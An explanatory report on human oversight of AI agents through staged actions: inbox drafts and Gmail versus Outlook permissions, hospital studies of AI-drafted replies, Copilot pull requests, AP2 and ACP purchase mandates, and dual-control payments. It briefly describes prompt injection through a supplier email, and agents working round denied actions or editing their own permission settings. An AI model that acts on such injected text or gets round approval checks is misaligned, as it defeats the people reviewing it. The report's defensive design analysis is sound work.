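# Staging an AI agent's actions as drafts for a human to commit

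## What is a staged action?

A staged action is an action that an AI agent has fully prepared but that takes effect only when a person commits it. A draft email is the most familiar example. The agent writes the reply, fills in the address and attaches the file, but a person must press send. A pull request works the same way in programming. It shows how a proposed change differs from the current code, and someone must merge it. In an accounts department, software may prepare a payment that a person then releases. Staging lets an agent work for hours without supervision while a person keeps the final decision on each item. It also changes that person's job from doing the tasks to reviewing finished ones, and much of the value of staging depends on how well they review.

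### The basic terms

An agent is software, usually built around a language model, that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal by using tools. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers, uses nearly this definition and excludes programs that only auto-complete code.

A language model only produces text. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (say, "send email") and supplies the parameters (the address, the subject, the body). The program around the model, called the runtime, receives the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Because the request comes before the action, the runtime or the tool itself can stage the action by storing it as a complete draft for a person to commit.

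A side effect is any change or disclosure outside the agent's own workspace, including one the agent causes while preparing a draft. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, gives examples such as issuing a payment, sending a message, deleting a file and creating a record in an external system. Such effects often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own the systems where they occur.

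In this report, a commit is the human act that makes a staged action take effect, such as sending, merging or paying. The commit point is the moment after which the action has an effect in the world that local undo cannot remove. The two usually coincide, but a bank that runs its transfers at four o'clock can leave hours between the click and the commit point. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines commit in terms of the runtime instead. A side effect commits when it becomes durable or externally visible, beyond what the runtime can roll back automatically. A file edit commits when the runtime moves it from a scratch copy into the real workspace, and a message commits when the runtime dispatches it. The "git commit" command only records a change in a local history, so the commit for code, as this report uses the term, is the merge.

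The reviewer is the person who decides whether to approve, edit or reject a staged action. Staged actions wait for a reviewer in a list called the pending queue.

Suppose the owner of a small software firm leaves an agent running overnight with access to the mailbox, the code repository and the accounts. By morning the pending queue holds forty items: thirty email replies, four pull requests, five supplier payments and one purchase. None of them has taken effect. The owner has to review all forty, but the items have little else in common. The owner can apologize for a clumsy reply, but may never recover money paid to the wrong account. A pull request can run to hundreds of lines, while the purchase lists only a product, a price and a delivery address.

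### From preparation to confirmation

To make one of the five supplier payments, the agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and composes a call to the payment tool. In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes for business software, the runtime then saves a snapshot of the whole request: the tool's name, the parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. It notifies the approver and gives the agent an identifier for the pending approval. The agent can then turn to the next invoice.

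The payment is now pending. The approval latency is the time from staging to the reviewer's decision, including the hours before anyone opens the queue.

The owner may approve the payment as it stands or correct the amount first. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) treats an edit as a separate kind of decision. The approval record holds digital fingerprints of the original, the change and the result, and only the edited version may run. The owner may also reject the payment. The agent still needs an answer then, because strict tool-calling interfaces require a result for every call. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) turns a denial into a message that instructs the model not to retry the action by other means. This makes the model less likely to look for a way round the refusal.

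If nobody decides in time, the request expires. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud services and devices, specifies that an expired question, a cancellation or an unavailable channel does not count as approval. Under the scheme in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval becomes invalid if the target, value or underlying state changes. For example, if a colleague alters the invoice record after the owner approves the action, the owner has to review it again.

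Approval and execution are separate steps. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a layer that authorises agents' actions. When a human approves an action, the system updates its recorded state and reruns its ordinary permission test, with the approval as one of the inputs, before releasing the action. An approved payment can still fail that test if the firm's policy has changed in the meantime.

The payment then runs and either succeeds or fails, but the outcome may be unclear if the connection drops after the request is sent and before the bank's response arrives. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) classes this case as a separate state, "unknown", and rules out automatic resubmission. The software must first check what happened to the request, using an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. Without that check, a retry could pay the supplier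 twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the approval record itself, so every retry is tied to the same approval. They add that a valid approval record does not guarantee delivery.

All of this comes from research designs. An ordinary drafts folder has almost none of these features. A draft has no expiry date and stays there until someone sends or deletes it, and nothing rechecks it against current conditions before it is sent.

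### Four alternatives to staging

Staging is one of several ways to divide an action between a person and an agent. The table sets it beside four others.

| Arrangement | When the person acts | What the agent does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged action | After preparation, before the effect | Prepares the item and goes on to other work | Nothing takes effect |
| Permission prompt | In the middle of the task, before one step | Halts and waits | The task stalls |
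| Standing permission | In advance, once for a whole class of actions | Acts without asking | The action runs |
| Delayed send | During a fixed interval after preparation | Announces the action, then carries it out | The action runs when the interval ends |
| Undo afterwards | After the effect | Has already acted | The effect remains |

A permission prompt halts a running agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the clearest case, in which the runtime suspends the agent's execution until the approver responds. An agent working overnight would stop at its first payment at 11 p.m., and in the morning the owner would find one question instead of the forty finished items that staging would have left. The boundary between a permission prompt and a staged action is thin, though. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the same kind of approval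 gate leaves the agent free to do other work, which makes the prompt a staged action.

Staged actions also let a reviewer judge more of the task at once than a prompt, which usually concerns a single step. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call team. Each step is reasonable by itself, and the leak is apparent only when someone follows the key from the log through the summary into the message. Their system, Cordon, holds back outgoing effects until it has validated the whole task. On 45 multi-step workflows that each led to a policy violation under plain execution, Cordon intercepted all 45 before commit, compared with 14 for stand-ins that the team modelled on existing defences. This is good evidence for holding effects back until the whole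 task is visible, but much weaker evidence that human review would work as well, because a reviewer might read the drafted message and not notice the key.

Standing permission authorizes a whole class of actions in advance, so they run without individual review. Real systems tend to combine it with other controls. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a deployment of coding agents for scientific computing, has three settings. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", it makes changes itself but needs confirmation before it submits a workflow or changes anything outside the user's own project folders. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The "approve" setting therefore includes a standing permission for edits inside the project folders. The designers excluded the rest of the home directory from this permission because an unconfirmed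 write there could change the agent's own permission settings.

A delayed send goes ahead unless the owner cancels it. If the owner oversleeps, forty delayed actions will all be carried out, whereas forty staged ones will still be waiting for approval. Staging and delayed send can look almost identical on a screen because both show a prepared action and a button.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the kind of effect it has. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effects that a runtime can hold back, effects that it can release and later reverse, and effects that are irreversible once released. Reversing an effect in the outside world generally means taking a second action to offset the first. A refund offsets a payment reasonably well, but the only way to offset a sent email is to send another. Tools for doing even this are scarce in the research literature,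 and only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* coded offered any rollback mechanism.

People combine these arrangements. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the output afterwards. Twelve of them worked at the researchers' own company, so the interviews show what some heavy users do but don't show how common each habit is.

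### Where the idea comes from

The usual source for the idea of levels of automation is Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The levels run from 1, where the human does everything, to 10, where the computer acts and ignores the human. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a condensed list, in which the computer at level 5 executes its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Staging is close to level 5 and delayed send is level 6. Johnson and colleagues complain that the condensed list leaves out much of the original table, which ran to three pages and separated the human's functions, such as approving an action, from the computer's, such as starting it. The table's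 title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a queue of forty mixed items falls outside its scope.

Dual control in banking is a precedent for staged actions. One employee enters a payment and a second must release it, so that a careless or dishonest person cannot move the money alone. An agent that prepares supplier payments takes the first employee's role.

The closest technical ancestor is the database transaction, a group of actions that either all take effect or all have no effect. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) distinguishes actions that the system can undo, such as changing a stored record, from "real" actions that it cannot, such as dispensing cash. The system must hold real actions until the transaction commits, so it keeps them in a log of deferred operations, which is a pending queue that no one reviews. When several machines take part, a coordinator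 checks whether each is prepared to commit. A machine that confirms can no longer back out on its own. If all confirm, the coordinator announces the commit.

The analogy fails when a staged action waits a long time for review. The transactions Gray had in mind lasted a second or two, and the database could lock the relevant records for that long. Gray listed transactions that last days or weeks as an open difficulty and suggested accepting weaker consistency for them, with locks held only while a transaction is active. A payment that waits overnight for its reviewer is one of these long transactions. The supplier's bank details can change while it waits, just as other programmers can change the code that a pull request is based on.

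The pull request began as little more than a message. Cipriani's *the pull request* (2024) dates its announcement by GitHub, the code-hosting company, to 23 February 2008. It notes that GitHub had launched without any code review and that the version-control program git already had a command for such requests. GitHub's launch note, *Oh yeah, there’s pull requests now*, presents the feature as a way to tell people who had copied a project that they need to pull in new changes, or for those people to ask the project's owner to do the same. GitHub's *Pull Requests 2.0* describes a later redesign that gave reviewers the cumulative changes to inspect and a dashboard of requests to work through, and gave every request a permanent address.

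### Three hazards for the reviewer

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user's wishes and an attacker's text can reach the agent in the same stream of input. The "new bank details" in a supplier's message could therefore end up in one of the five payments.

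Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with less checking than it needs. For example, a reviewer might approve a payment without opening the invoice because the agent has already matched the two.

Habituation is the decline in a person's attention to requests after many similar, harmless ones. After reviewing twenty-nine email replies that were fine, the owner may only skim the thirtieth.

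## How do inbox agents draft messages for people to send?

An inbox agent reads a person's email and writes replies, which stay in the drafts folder until the person sends them. Suppose a customer emails someone at a software firm at 9 p.m. to ask for a call on Thursday and a copy of the price list. The agent reads the earlier messages in the thread, checks the recipient's calendar for a free hour and finds the price list in the firm's files. It then saves a draft reply with the list attached. In the morning, the recipient changes the time of the call and sends the reply.

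An agent's software can create a draft and send it in separate requests to the mail service. For Outlook mail, it makes these requests through Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface for outside programs. Microsoft's *message: createReply* documents the request that creates a draft reply. The software can then revise the draft and send it with another request. If the customer's message names a separate reply-to address, the reply should go there instead of to the address the message came from, so the owner has to check the recipient line as well as the text.

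This sequence doesn't force the agent to stop at the draft, because Microsoft also lets software create and send a message in a single action. The mail service can block sending by a program that lacks permission, or the agent's runtime can ask the user before sending. Sometimes the only safeguard is an instruction telling the model to wait.

### Permission to draft and permission to send

When a user connects an agent to a mailbox, a consent screen lists the permissions the agent's software requests. The mail service then blocks any action those permissions do not cover. If the user can allow drafting without sending, no mistake by the model can send a message through that connection.

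Microsoft lets an inbox agent draft messages without being able to send them, because the two actions require different permissions. Creating a reply draft requires Mail.ReadWrite, and sending an existing draft requires Mail.Send. A variant of Mail.ReadWrite covers shared mailboxes, where colleagues may see a draft before anyone sends it. The unofficial reference page *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* reproduces that variant's description, which explicitly excludes sending.

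Google's list of Gmail permissions includes one for sending alone but none for drafting alone, so Google's servers won't stop an agent that can save drafts from sending them. Google describes the gmail.compose permission as "Manage drafts and send emails", and accepts it for the request that sends an existing draft. The broader permissions that cover drafts also cover sending.

| Permission | Create and edit drafts | Send email |
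|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.compose | Yes | Yes |
| Gmail: gmail.modify | Yes | Yes |
| Gmail: gmail.send | No | Yes |
| Microsoft: Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | No |
| Microsoft: Mail.Send | No | Yes |

Microsoft's separation protects the user only if the agent's software does not also hold Mail.Send. A product that offers sending as an option needs both permissions, so whether the agent stops before sending again depends on the product. Mail.ReadWrite is also broad: until the end of 2026, software that holds it can alter the subject, text and recipients of mail the user has already received. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announced that from December 31 such changes will require a stronger permission, which an administrator must approve. Drafts will remain editable as before. The change matters for review because a person who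 checks a draft against the customer's original message needs that message to be unaltered.

### Stops that depend on the product

With Gmail, the agent's own software has to prevent it from sending email. The developer can give the model no tool for sending, so that it can only write drafts. This safeguard is reasonably firm, but the software around the model still holds a credential that could send the drafts. The user therefore relies on the developer's code, whereas an Outlook user could rely on the mail server to block sending.

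Instructing an agent to send only on request is a much weaker safeguard than giving it a tool that can only save drafts. OpenWork Labs, whose software connects agents to mail accounts, provides both kinds of tool. *Create a reply draft for a selected Outlook message* specifies a tool that uses Mail.ReadWrite, saves a draft for the user to review and never sends it. The tool in *Send an existing Gmail draft* does send, and its description includes an instruction to do so only when the user explicitly requests it. A model has to interpret that condition, and if the owner writes "deal with the customer's email", it could reasonably take this as a request either to send or to draft. The model also reads the condition alongside the emails, which may contain concealed instructions from an attacker.

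The point at which an agent must stop for a human can change while its connection to the mailbox stays in place, as happened with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. An early version of Anthropic's help page listed creating or modifying emails as unsupported. Anthropic added sending for paying users on August 18, 2026. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, called the earlier lack of this feature a notable omission. Anthropic said users would control when Claude needed their approval, but one user quoted in TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* feared that a reply might reveal the user's costs or another client's intellectual property.

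From the start, Claude asked by default before sending, replying to or forwarding an email, and Anthropic still stated this default without qualification in late October. By late November, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* made an exception for "Auto mode", in which Claude can send emails without asking unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve every email can choose the Manual mode or, where available, set the tool to "Always ask". On the Team and Enterprise plans, the account's owners decide whether members may let Claude take these actions without asking.

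Users can now choose in Claude's settings between approving each message individually and granting something close to a standing permission. Google's consent screen correctly mentions sending, but it doesn't show whether Claude will ask first, because that depends on a setting Google does not control. A user who wants Claude to always ask before sending has to check that setting, and check it again when the product changes.

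### What hospitals have measured

US hospitals have measured drafting for human approval more closely than anyone else. Patients send questions through an online portal to an inbox in the hospital's electronic health record. Since 2023, some hospitals have had a language model draft the replies. A clinician can start from the draft or a blank reply, and nothing reaches the patient until the clinician sends it.

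*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analyzed the logs of a system that drafts replies to patients' messages at a large health system in New York City. From October 2023 to August 2024, the 75 healthcare professionals in the study used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model, with the clearest gains among physicians. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

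Replies that began from a draft were somewhat faster. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the university's account of the same study, reports a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, across more than 55,000 messages. That is a saving of just under 7%. However, clinicians chose when to use a draft and may well have done so for the easier messages, so the true saving could be smaller.

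Time spent on unused drafts could easily cancel the time saved. As a rough calculation, suppose 100 messages arrive, the software drafts a reply to each, and clinicians answer 20. If they start from the draft in a fifth of those answers, they use four drafts and save about a minute and a half. Spending one second on each of the other 96 drafts would cancel that. If the 19.4% instead refers to all 100 drafts, clinicians save almost eight minutes, and spending six seconds on each unused draft would cancel it. Clinicians can ignore the draft when they don't intend to reply, so they may lose less time than this. But NYU Tandon reports that in many cases the time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts offset the time saved.

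*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* compared 52 physicians at UC San Diego Health who received access to drafts, some immediately and some later, with 70 controls. Access was associated with longer reading times, no change in the time spent replying, and significantly longer replies. The physicians tended to keep the drafts' pleasantries and rewrite the substance.

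Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in live clinical systems. Average use of drafts was no higher than 20% in the live pilots that reported it, and reply time did not change significantly in any that measured it. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In all seven studies that compared lengths, whether live or simulated, the AI's replies were considerably longer than those written by people. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports low adoption, almost universal editing and inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies.

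Clinicians nonetheless often like the drafts. In a pilot with 162 clinicians that Hu and colleagues include, reading and writing times did not change, but scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even when it takes as long. People can also misjudge how much time they save. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of healthcare professionals who used AI for clinical documents, users estimated that they saved about 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of comparable non-users. Feeling relieved is valuable in a profession with high burnout, but it is poor evidence that the work has become faster.

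### How much editing a draft needs

If few clinicians send a draft unchanged, the effort of correcting it matters as much as the effort of reading it. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) tried to estimate the effort of correcting drafts using 146,000 conversations from a rural hospital system linked to Dartmouth College, in which clinicians had written all the replies themselves. The team used 144,000 conversations to train models and built its test sets from the rest, partly by paying clinicians to write new replies.

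A second model, which the team trained as a judge, compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. It took the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the draft. This gives two numbers. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The team combined them in a standard score:

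F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 would mean that the clinician had nothing to add or delete. The team interprets the score as the expected reduction in editing, assuming that adding text takes as much effort as deleting it.

The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 when its instructions listed the kinds of content clinicians include. Its precision was 0.20, so by this measure a clinician would delete about four-fifths of the draft. Its recall was 0.43, so the draft omitted more than half of what the clinician wanted to write. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reached 0.25 after the team trained it on the hospital's material.

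The content of the drafts helps explain the low scores. Without special instructions or training, the small models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. They asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux felt constantly nauseous. The AI suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. A draft like the AI's can read well, so a reviewer who only polishes the wording would miss the problem.

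However, the 0.26 almost certainly overstates how much clinicians would edit drafts in practice. When Seegmiller and colleagues scored one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the result was only 0.24. Clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message, and many would presumably send a good draft that differed from what they would have written. The study measured the distance between two texts, and no clinician edited a live draft. Dartmouth's announcement misleadingly describes the portal as using AI to draft responses, but according to the paper, the hospital does not allow the team's models to be used for live messages.

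In the announcement, Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, suggests that editing 75% of a message may take a physician longer than writing one from scratch. Burdick guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when the physician edits less than 30%. The best score in the study would leave roughly 74% of the editing still to do. That figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as Burdick's thresholds, which are a clinician's guess, but drafts of this quality seem far from providing a clear benefit.

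People can reduce the effort of editing a draft by telling the AI what to change. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft directly or instructing the model to revise it. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients expected. Instructing the model took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors, and there were also signs of automation bias. Nine doctors are too few to settle which method is better, but the results suggest that an owner who tells the agent to "make it friendlier" should reread the whole email before sending it.

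### Older models and unwanted drafts

All seven live studies in Hu and colleagues' review used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, inside Epic's health-records software. The New York hospital also used a private version of GPT-4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI on par with humans in drafting MyChart messages, study finds*. Seegmiller and colleagues tested three newer commercial models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-OSS. They also tested three small models that a hospital can run on its own machines, Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B and Qwen3-8B. All of these models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the low rates of use may partly reflect poor drafts that a current model would not produce.

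In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 selected messages without knowing where each draft came from. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from hospital-managed systems averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the hospital-managed systems' drafts to need less editing, rating them about 1.4 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.38 for Epic's. The study did not measure editing time, and the clinicians judged the drafts outside their normal work. Still, the gap is large enough that the 20% figure should not be treated as a fixed limit on how many drafts people will use.

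Better drafts would not help when nobody wanted a draft. Clinicians, by comparison, have to write a note after every visit, so a drafted note is nearly always relevant. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a small study in an orthopedic office, physicians took 55 seconds on average to edit an AI-drafted note and 81 seconds to write one from scratch. A meta-analysis, *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, covered 17 studies that included the time spent editing. Sixteen found a notable decrease in documentation time, and the exception was a study of replies to patients' inbox messages.

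The results in the meta-analysis varied widely, and their pattern is consistent with small unfavorable studies having gone unpublished. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a randomized pilot in Kyoto, found no clear benefit. The 17 physicians who completed it wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished each summary about a minute sooner, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower, and their referrals took longer. The overall contrast with inbox replies is still plausible, because many replies are so short that reading a long draft takes about as long as writing the answer, and many messages need no answer.

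The most promising remedy is therefore to draft fewer replies. The New York researchers suggest generating drafts only for messages likely to benefit from one. A person who asks Claude to reply to a particular thread has already chosen the message, so they at least want the draft. The owner's overnight agent has to guess which messages deserve a reply, and every unwanted draft adds to the pending queue.

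## How are code changes, purchases and payments staged?

An agent that can save a draft in Gmail can also send it, so the user depends on the agent's software to stop before sending. Code-hosting services and banks can have their servers refuse to carry out an action until someone other than its preparer approves it, whatever the agent's software does. This keeps a person in control only if the approver is a person, and some products released in 2026 let software approve as well.

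### From an issue to a merged code change

Suppose a customer of the small software firm complains that its app adds sales tax twice. A developer writes this up as an issue, GitHub's term for a description of a bug or task, and assigns it to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's background coding agent. GitHub's *Application card* describes the next steps. The agent combines the issue with other information about the project and starts work on a temporary machine with restricted internet access. It edits the code on a branch, a separate version that leaves the official one untouched, then runs tests and opens a pull request. According to Microsoft's *Summary* of its training course on the agent, the pull request opens as a draft. GitHub blocks merging a draft until someone marks it as ready for review.

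When the agent finishes, it describes its changes in the pull request and asks the developer for a review. If the developer notices, for example, that the agent corrected the total on the screen but not the one in the database, they can mention @copilot in a comment to send the agent back to work on the same branch. The agent responds only to people who have permission to change the repository, so a stranger who comments on a public project cannot redirect it. For each change, GitHub lists Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author, and links to the log of the agent's session.

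GitHub blocks the agent from merging pull requests and applies to it whatever rules the firm has set for its human developers. The agent can upload code to only one branch, either the branch of the pull request where someone mentioned it or a new one whose name begins with "copilot/". It cannot write to the default branch, which normally holds the official version. GitHub also advises firms to require a specific team's approval for edits to the files that configure Copilot. Without that protection, a hurried reviewer could merge a change that alters the agent's instructions for its next task.

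A firm can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count towards that number. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, an older training page, states that this person can't approve the pull request at all. Under either rule, someone else has to approve it.

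GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, but when Copilot writes the code, Copilot is formally the author. Without this rule, the developer who requested the change could supply the one approval the firm requires. A dishonest employee could then have the agent write any code and get it into the product without a colleague seeing it.

However, the rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals. There, the developer who assigned the issue can review the result and merge it without a second person checking it. A firm with only one programmer has little choice but to work this way, because it has no one else to approve Copilot's pull requests.

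Before the merge, GitHub also requires human approval to run its automated jobs, called workflows, on Copilot's changes. By default, someone with write access must inspect the code and click "Approve and run workflows", because workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, and a pull request can change the workflows themselves. Administrators can turn this requirement off. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* explains that Copilot runs some security checks of its own before it asks for a review.

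### When software approves or merges code

A second GitHub product, Copilot code review, reads pull requests and comments on them. In August, GitHub (2026) extended its automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. Days later, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators could let the product's approval count towards the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

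GitHub did not specify in the announcement whether such an approval counts when Copilot also wrote the code. If it does, a firm that requires one approval could meet its own rule without any human review. That would conflict with GitHub's advice in the *Application card* to use Copilot code review to supplement human reviews, not replace them.

Software can also complete the merge. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes auto-merge, which merges a pull request once all required reviews and checks have passed. Agent Merge, a feature of the GitHub Copilot desktop app, also fixes whatever is blocking the merge, including failed checks and reviewers' objections. After a user switches it on for a pull request, it works in the background, merges as soon as GitHub allows, and then turns itself off. The version that runs in GitHub's cloud only repairs failed workflows and resolves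 conflicts with other people's changes, but users can combine it with auto-merge for a similar result.

A person who switches on Agent Merge still chooses to merge, but may do so before the agent has written the final code. That is closer to giving standing permission for one pull request than to committing a finished draft. If the firm requires a colleague's approval, that approval becomes the safeguard, because GitHub will not merge without it. Otherwise, switching on the feature may be the last thing anyone does before the code is merged. A human merges Copilot's work by default, but firms can now configure GitHub so that this no longer happens.

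### Two ways to authorize a purchase

An online shop that receives an order from an agent can't tell whether the customer wanted it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy or pay for.

Suppose the owner of the software firm asks a shopping agent for a new laptop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a customer who is present to confirm the order:

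1. The agent chooses a laptop and asks the shop to prepare a checkout with the final details. The shop signs it.
2. The agent passes the checkout to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the order to the owner.
3. The owner approves the order, which produces two signed mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.
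4. The shop and the payment companies verify their mandates, and the purchase goes through.

AP2 calls these mandates "closed" because they apply to one checkout. The checkout is the staged action, and the owner commits it by signing. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the trusted surface must use ordinary code, not a language model, to display the order and collect the approval.

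If the owner wants the laptop only when its price falls below $900, the price may drop while the owner is asleep and can't approve the purchase. For such cases, AP2 has an "open" mandate, which the owner signs in advance and which contains the conditions for the purchase and identifies the agent that may use it. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandate itself and sends both mandates to the shop, which checks the order against the owner's conditions. Older descriptions of AP2 use the names "Cart Mandate" for approval of a specific cart and "Intent Mandate" for approval in advance.

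An open mandate is a narrow standing permission that many different orders might satisfy, but it should lead to only one purchase. An agent may not present it again unless the previous attempt was rejected, and AP2 recommends that it expire as soon as the task allows. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also requires the agent to tell the user what it understands the purchase to be and get approval. A shop that is unsure what the customer wants can also require the customer to return and confirm.

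The protection depends heavily on how precisely the conditions capture what the user wants. In one of the documentation's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. Software can easily check the number of tickets and the price. "Near the main stage" is harder, because AP2 requires each type of condition to come with an exact procedure for testing it. The agent would have to turn the phrase into something like a list of seating sections, and the list could be wrong. A careful user would check the list before signing, because the shop will test the order against the list, not the original request.

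When the customer is present, AP2 may add little. According to its specification, a conventional web checkout can often replace the agent's part in the approval. The owner's agent could choose the laptop and leave the owner to pay on the shop's website.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) keeps the buyer inside the agent's app instead. In ACP's *Architecture*, the agent opens a checkout session with the seller, who calculates the price, tax and shipping. The app displays these, and the buyer can change the options before authorizing payment. The app then obtains a payment token, which replaces the card details and works only for a specified seller, up to a set amount and until a set date. It sends the token to the seller, who charges the buyer and ships the goods. Adyen, a payment company that supports ACP, makes the token valid for a single use.

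The buyer's authorization is therefore the commit in ACP, as the signature is in AP2. But ACP's architecture has no equivalent of AP2's separate trusted surface. The company that runs the agent also builds the confirmation screen and collects the payment details. It can do this with ordinary code, but the buyer has to trust it to do so, much as a Gmail user has to trust the developer of an inbox agent. The token's limits protect well against a dishonest seller or a thief, but less well against a faulty agent app, because the app requests the token and its limits.

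Both protocols were still developing in late 2026. AP2 had reached version 0.2, and Google had donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless login standards. AP2's first version covers card payments, with bank transfers planned for later. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists OpenAI, Stripe and Meta as ACP's maintainers, dates the stable revision to April 17, 2026, and describes ACP as the specification behind OpenAI's "Buy It in ChatGPT" feature. A guide from Eco, another vendor, mentions a "production retreat" for ACP. Developers can build on either protocol, but these vendors' pages are poor evidence of how many people buy anything this way.

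### Payments that need two approvals

A firm's online banking portal typically enforces dual control through separate permissions to create payments and to release them. The preparer enters the supplier's name, account number, amount and payment date. The portal then holds the payment until the approver releases it. If the firm has turned on dual approval, the bank rejects any attempt by the preparer to release the same payment. Many firms also set thresholds, such as one approver for small payments and two for large ones.

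If an agent prepares payments, the firm can give it a login that can create them but not release them. The bank will enforce that limit even if an attacker takes control of the agent. An Outlook connection can be limited in a similar way, with permission to write drafts but not to send them.

Replacing the preparer with an agent can weaken dual approval. Suppose a bookkeeper used to enter supplier payments and the owner released them. If an agent replaces the bookkeeper, the bank still sees two users, but only one is a person. If the owner also instructs the agent, the owner controls both steps. GitHub prevents the same problem by not counting approval from the person who asked for the change. A bank can't easily do this, because it doesn't know who instructed the agent. The firm has to keep the separation itself, for example by requiring two people to approve every payment the agent prepares.

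Cryptocurrency has no bank to hold a payment back. The computers that run the network accept any transaction with valid digital signatures, which people make with secret keys. A multi-signature wallet has *n* keys and releases money only when a payment has signatures from at least *m* of them. In a 2-of-3 wallet, one key holder can propose and sign a payment, but the money doesn't move until one of the other two signs as well.

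If agents hold some of the keys, the number of people who must sign is smaller than *m*. With *a* keys in the hands of agents, the minimum number of human signatures is

h = max(0, m − a)

If an agent holds one key to a 2-of-3 wallet, a payment needs only one person's signature. If agents hold two of the keys, they can spend the money without anyone's approval. A firm that wants two people to approve every payment could use a 3-of-4 wallet and give the agent one key. It is simpler to let the agent prepare transactions without holding a key, so that a 2-of-3 wallet always needs two people's signatures.

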